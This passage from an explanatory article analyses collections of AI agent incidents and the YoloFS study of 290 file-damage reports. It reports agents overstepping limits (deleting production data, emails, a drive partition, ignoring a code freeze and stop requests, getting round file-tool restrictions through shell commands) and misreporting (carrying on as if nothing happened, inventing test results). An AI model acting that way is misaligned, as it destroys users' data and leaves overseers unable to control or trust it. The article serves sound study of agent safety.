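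The most striking difference is in the second row. It fits the condition for timely intervention, since an agent may have acted before anyone sees the problem. PocketOS belongs in this row, as does a financial firm whose agent exported 45,000 customer records without an approval step. The firm's log recorded the export only after the data had left.

Attempts to stop an agent can fail for ordinary reasons. A director of alignment at Meta saw an agent called OpenClaw deleting emails from her inbox and repeatedly messaged it from her phone to stop, with no effect. She had to get to her computer to end the program, and by then more than 200 emails had been permanently deleted. Estimates of reaction time should therefore include the time needed to reach a device that can stop the agent. At an Australian telecoms company, a bot also kept sending out unneeded technicians while staff were trying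 to stop it.

Some incidents had no effective repair. Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear a project's temporary files but deleted an entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and recovery attempts mostly failed. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place. That member had never used the agent, so a prompt to the agent's user, or a review by that user, would not have given the member a say.

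Wang, Zhu and colleagues rightly draw no conclusions from the size of these differences. The incidents span a decade, and those with high autonomy are mostly recent, so products, reporting habits and autonomy all changed together. The coding also depends on what journalists wrote. The researchers could not record a failed attempt to stop the agent if the article did not mention it, so the true number among these incidents may be higher than the 42 documented.

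Papers can also repeat errors from early coverage. The paper cites the deletion of PocketOS's backups as an example of an action that destroyed the means of undoing it, although Railway had recovered the data more than four months before the researchers last consulted the entry.

### The 290 reports of damaged or leaked files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the paper that presents YoloFS, draws on 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, of which 205 are issues that users and developers filed on GitHub. Such reports include many small problems that newspapers would never cover. Only 158 of the 290 describe confirmed harm, while 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point out a weakness that nobody had shown to have consequences.

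The researchers found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. These include 80 in which the user had set the harness to approve actions automatically and the 31 with uninformative prompts mentioned earlier. Six reports fall into both groups.

Approval prompts would probably not have prevented most of the 80 cases. If users had caught dangerous commands at the same rate as Anthropic's paid testers (13.6%), they would have stopped about 11 of the cases. Real users might catch more or fewer, but this estimate is a reason not to assume that manual approval would have helped just because a report lists automatic approval as a cause.

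Other causes were more common. The model was a contributing cause in 168 reports and the harness in 218, again with overlap. In 38 reports the model ignored an instruction, as the Replit agent did with the freeze. In 28, the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's input when it shortened a long history, so a model better at following instructions would not have helped. In 77 reports the agent got around a restriction on the harness's file tools by running a shell command with the same effect.

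Users may also remove safeguards that get in the way. One Cursor user switched off deletion protection so the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The researchers also recorded what happened after the damage, for the 207 reports that describe harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the information was available:

- 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did.
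- In 68% of reports the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it acknowledged the harm, and in 11% it gave a false account, for instance by inventing test results.
- 31% of the harm was easy to repair and 29% took considerable effort. Another 17% was partly permanent and 23% was a total loss.

The first figure almost certainly overstates how quickly people notice damage, because users can report only what they have noticed. The cases that users never noticed come from security researchers. Selective reporting also affects the data on repair to some extent, since someone who restores a file in ten seconds has little reason to write about it. The share of permanent losses among all damaged files is therefore probably lower than 40%.

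### Why these collections give no failure rate

Incident repositories mainly record cases where safeguards were missing or failed, so they cannot show how often the same safeguards succeed. For example, if the refund shop's manager approves the €180 payment at call 23 and the mistake becomes public, the case may enter a repository as a failure of human review, but nobody writes an incident report if she rejects the payment.

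Incident reports also lack a count of runs that went well. The file study includes 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex, but it has no usage figures. If people used Claude Code twice as much during that period, it would have had fewer reports per run. Differences in how readily users file public reports would distort the comparison further.

Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the 290 reports, and Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. The similarity of these figures does not show that switching off prompts makes almost no difference, because the reports cover 13 products, date partly from an earlier period and include weaknesses that caused no harm. Sessions also differ in length and in what is at stake. A fair comparison would need reports and usage counts from the same product over the same months.

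Public attention also biases incident reports towards dramatic cases. A deletion that takes nine seconds makes a good headline, while an agent that gets one refund in 50 wrong for a year may cost more without anyone writing about it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues expect their sources to over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism.

### An agent's explanation is not evidence of the cause

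After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken every principle it was given. Crane presented this as a written confession, and many news reports quoted it. The Replit agent likewise wrote that it had "panicked".

A language model that explains an earlier action is writing new text based on its current input, and it may have no reliable information about what produced the action. That input includes the question, and Lemkin's question already stated that the agent had deleted the database without permission during a freeze. A model is likely to respond with an apology that repeats the accusation, whether or not the details are correct. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleled our production database in 9 seconds”* warned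 readers for this reason that some details came from the chatbot. Lemkin's Replit agent was wrong about whether rollback would work, which is a much simpler question than why it deleted the database.

Parts of such an explanation can still be checked. The record of the run would show whether the PocketOS agent opened Railway's documentation or looked up which environment the volume belonged to. Railway's logs show which request arrived, and the token's settings show why Railway accepted it. These records cannot confirm that the agent "guessed", but an operator can use them to identify the safeguards that would have stopped the request, and can add those safeguards without knowing why the model produced it.

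Explanations from companies need checking too, because Railway, Amazon and TV4 all had reputations or contracts to protect. Crane was also in a dispute with two suppliers when he wrote his account. All these accounts are most reliable where opposing parties agree, as Crane and Railway do on the recovery of the data.
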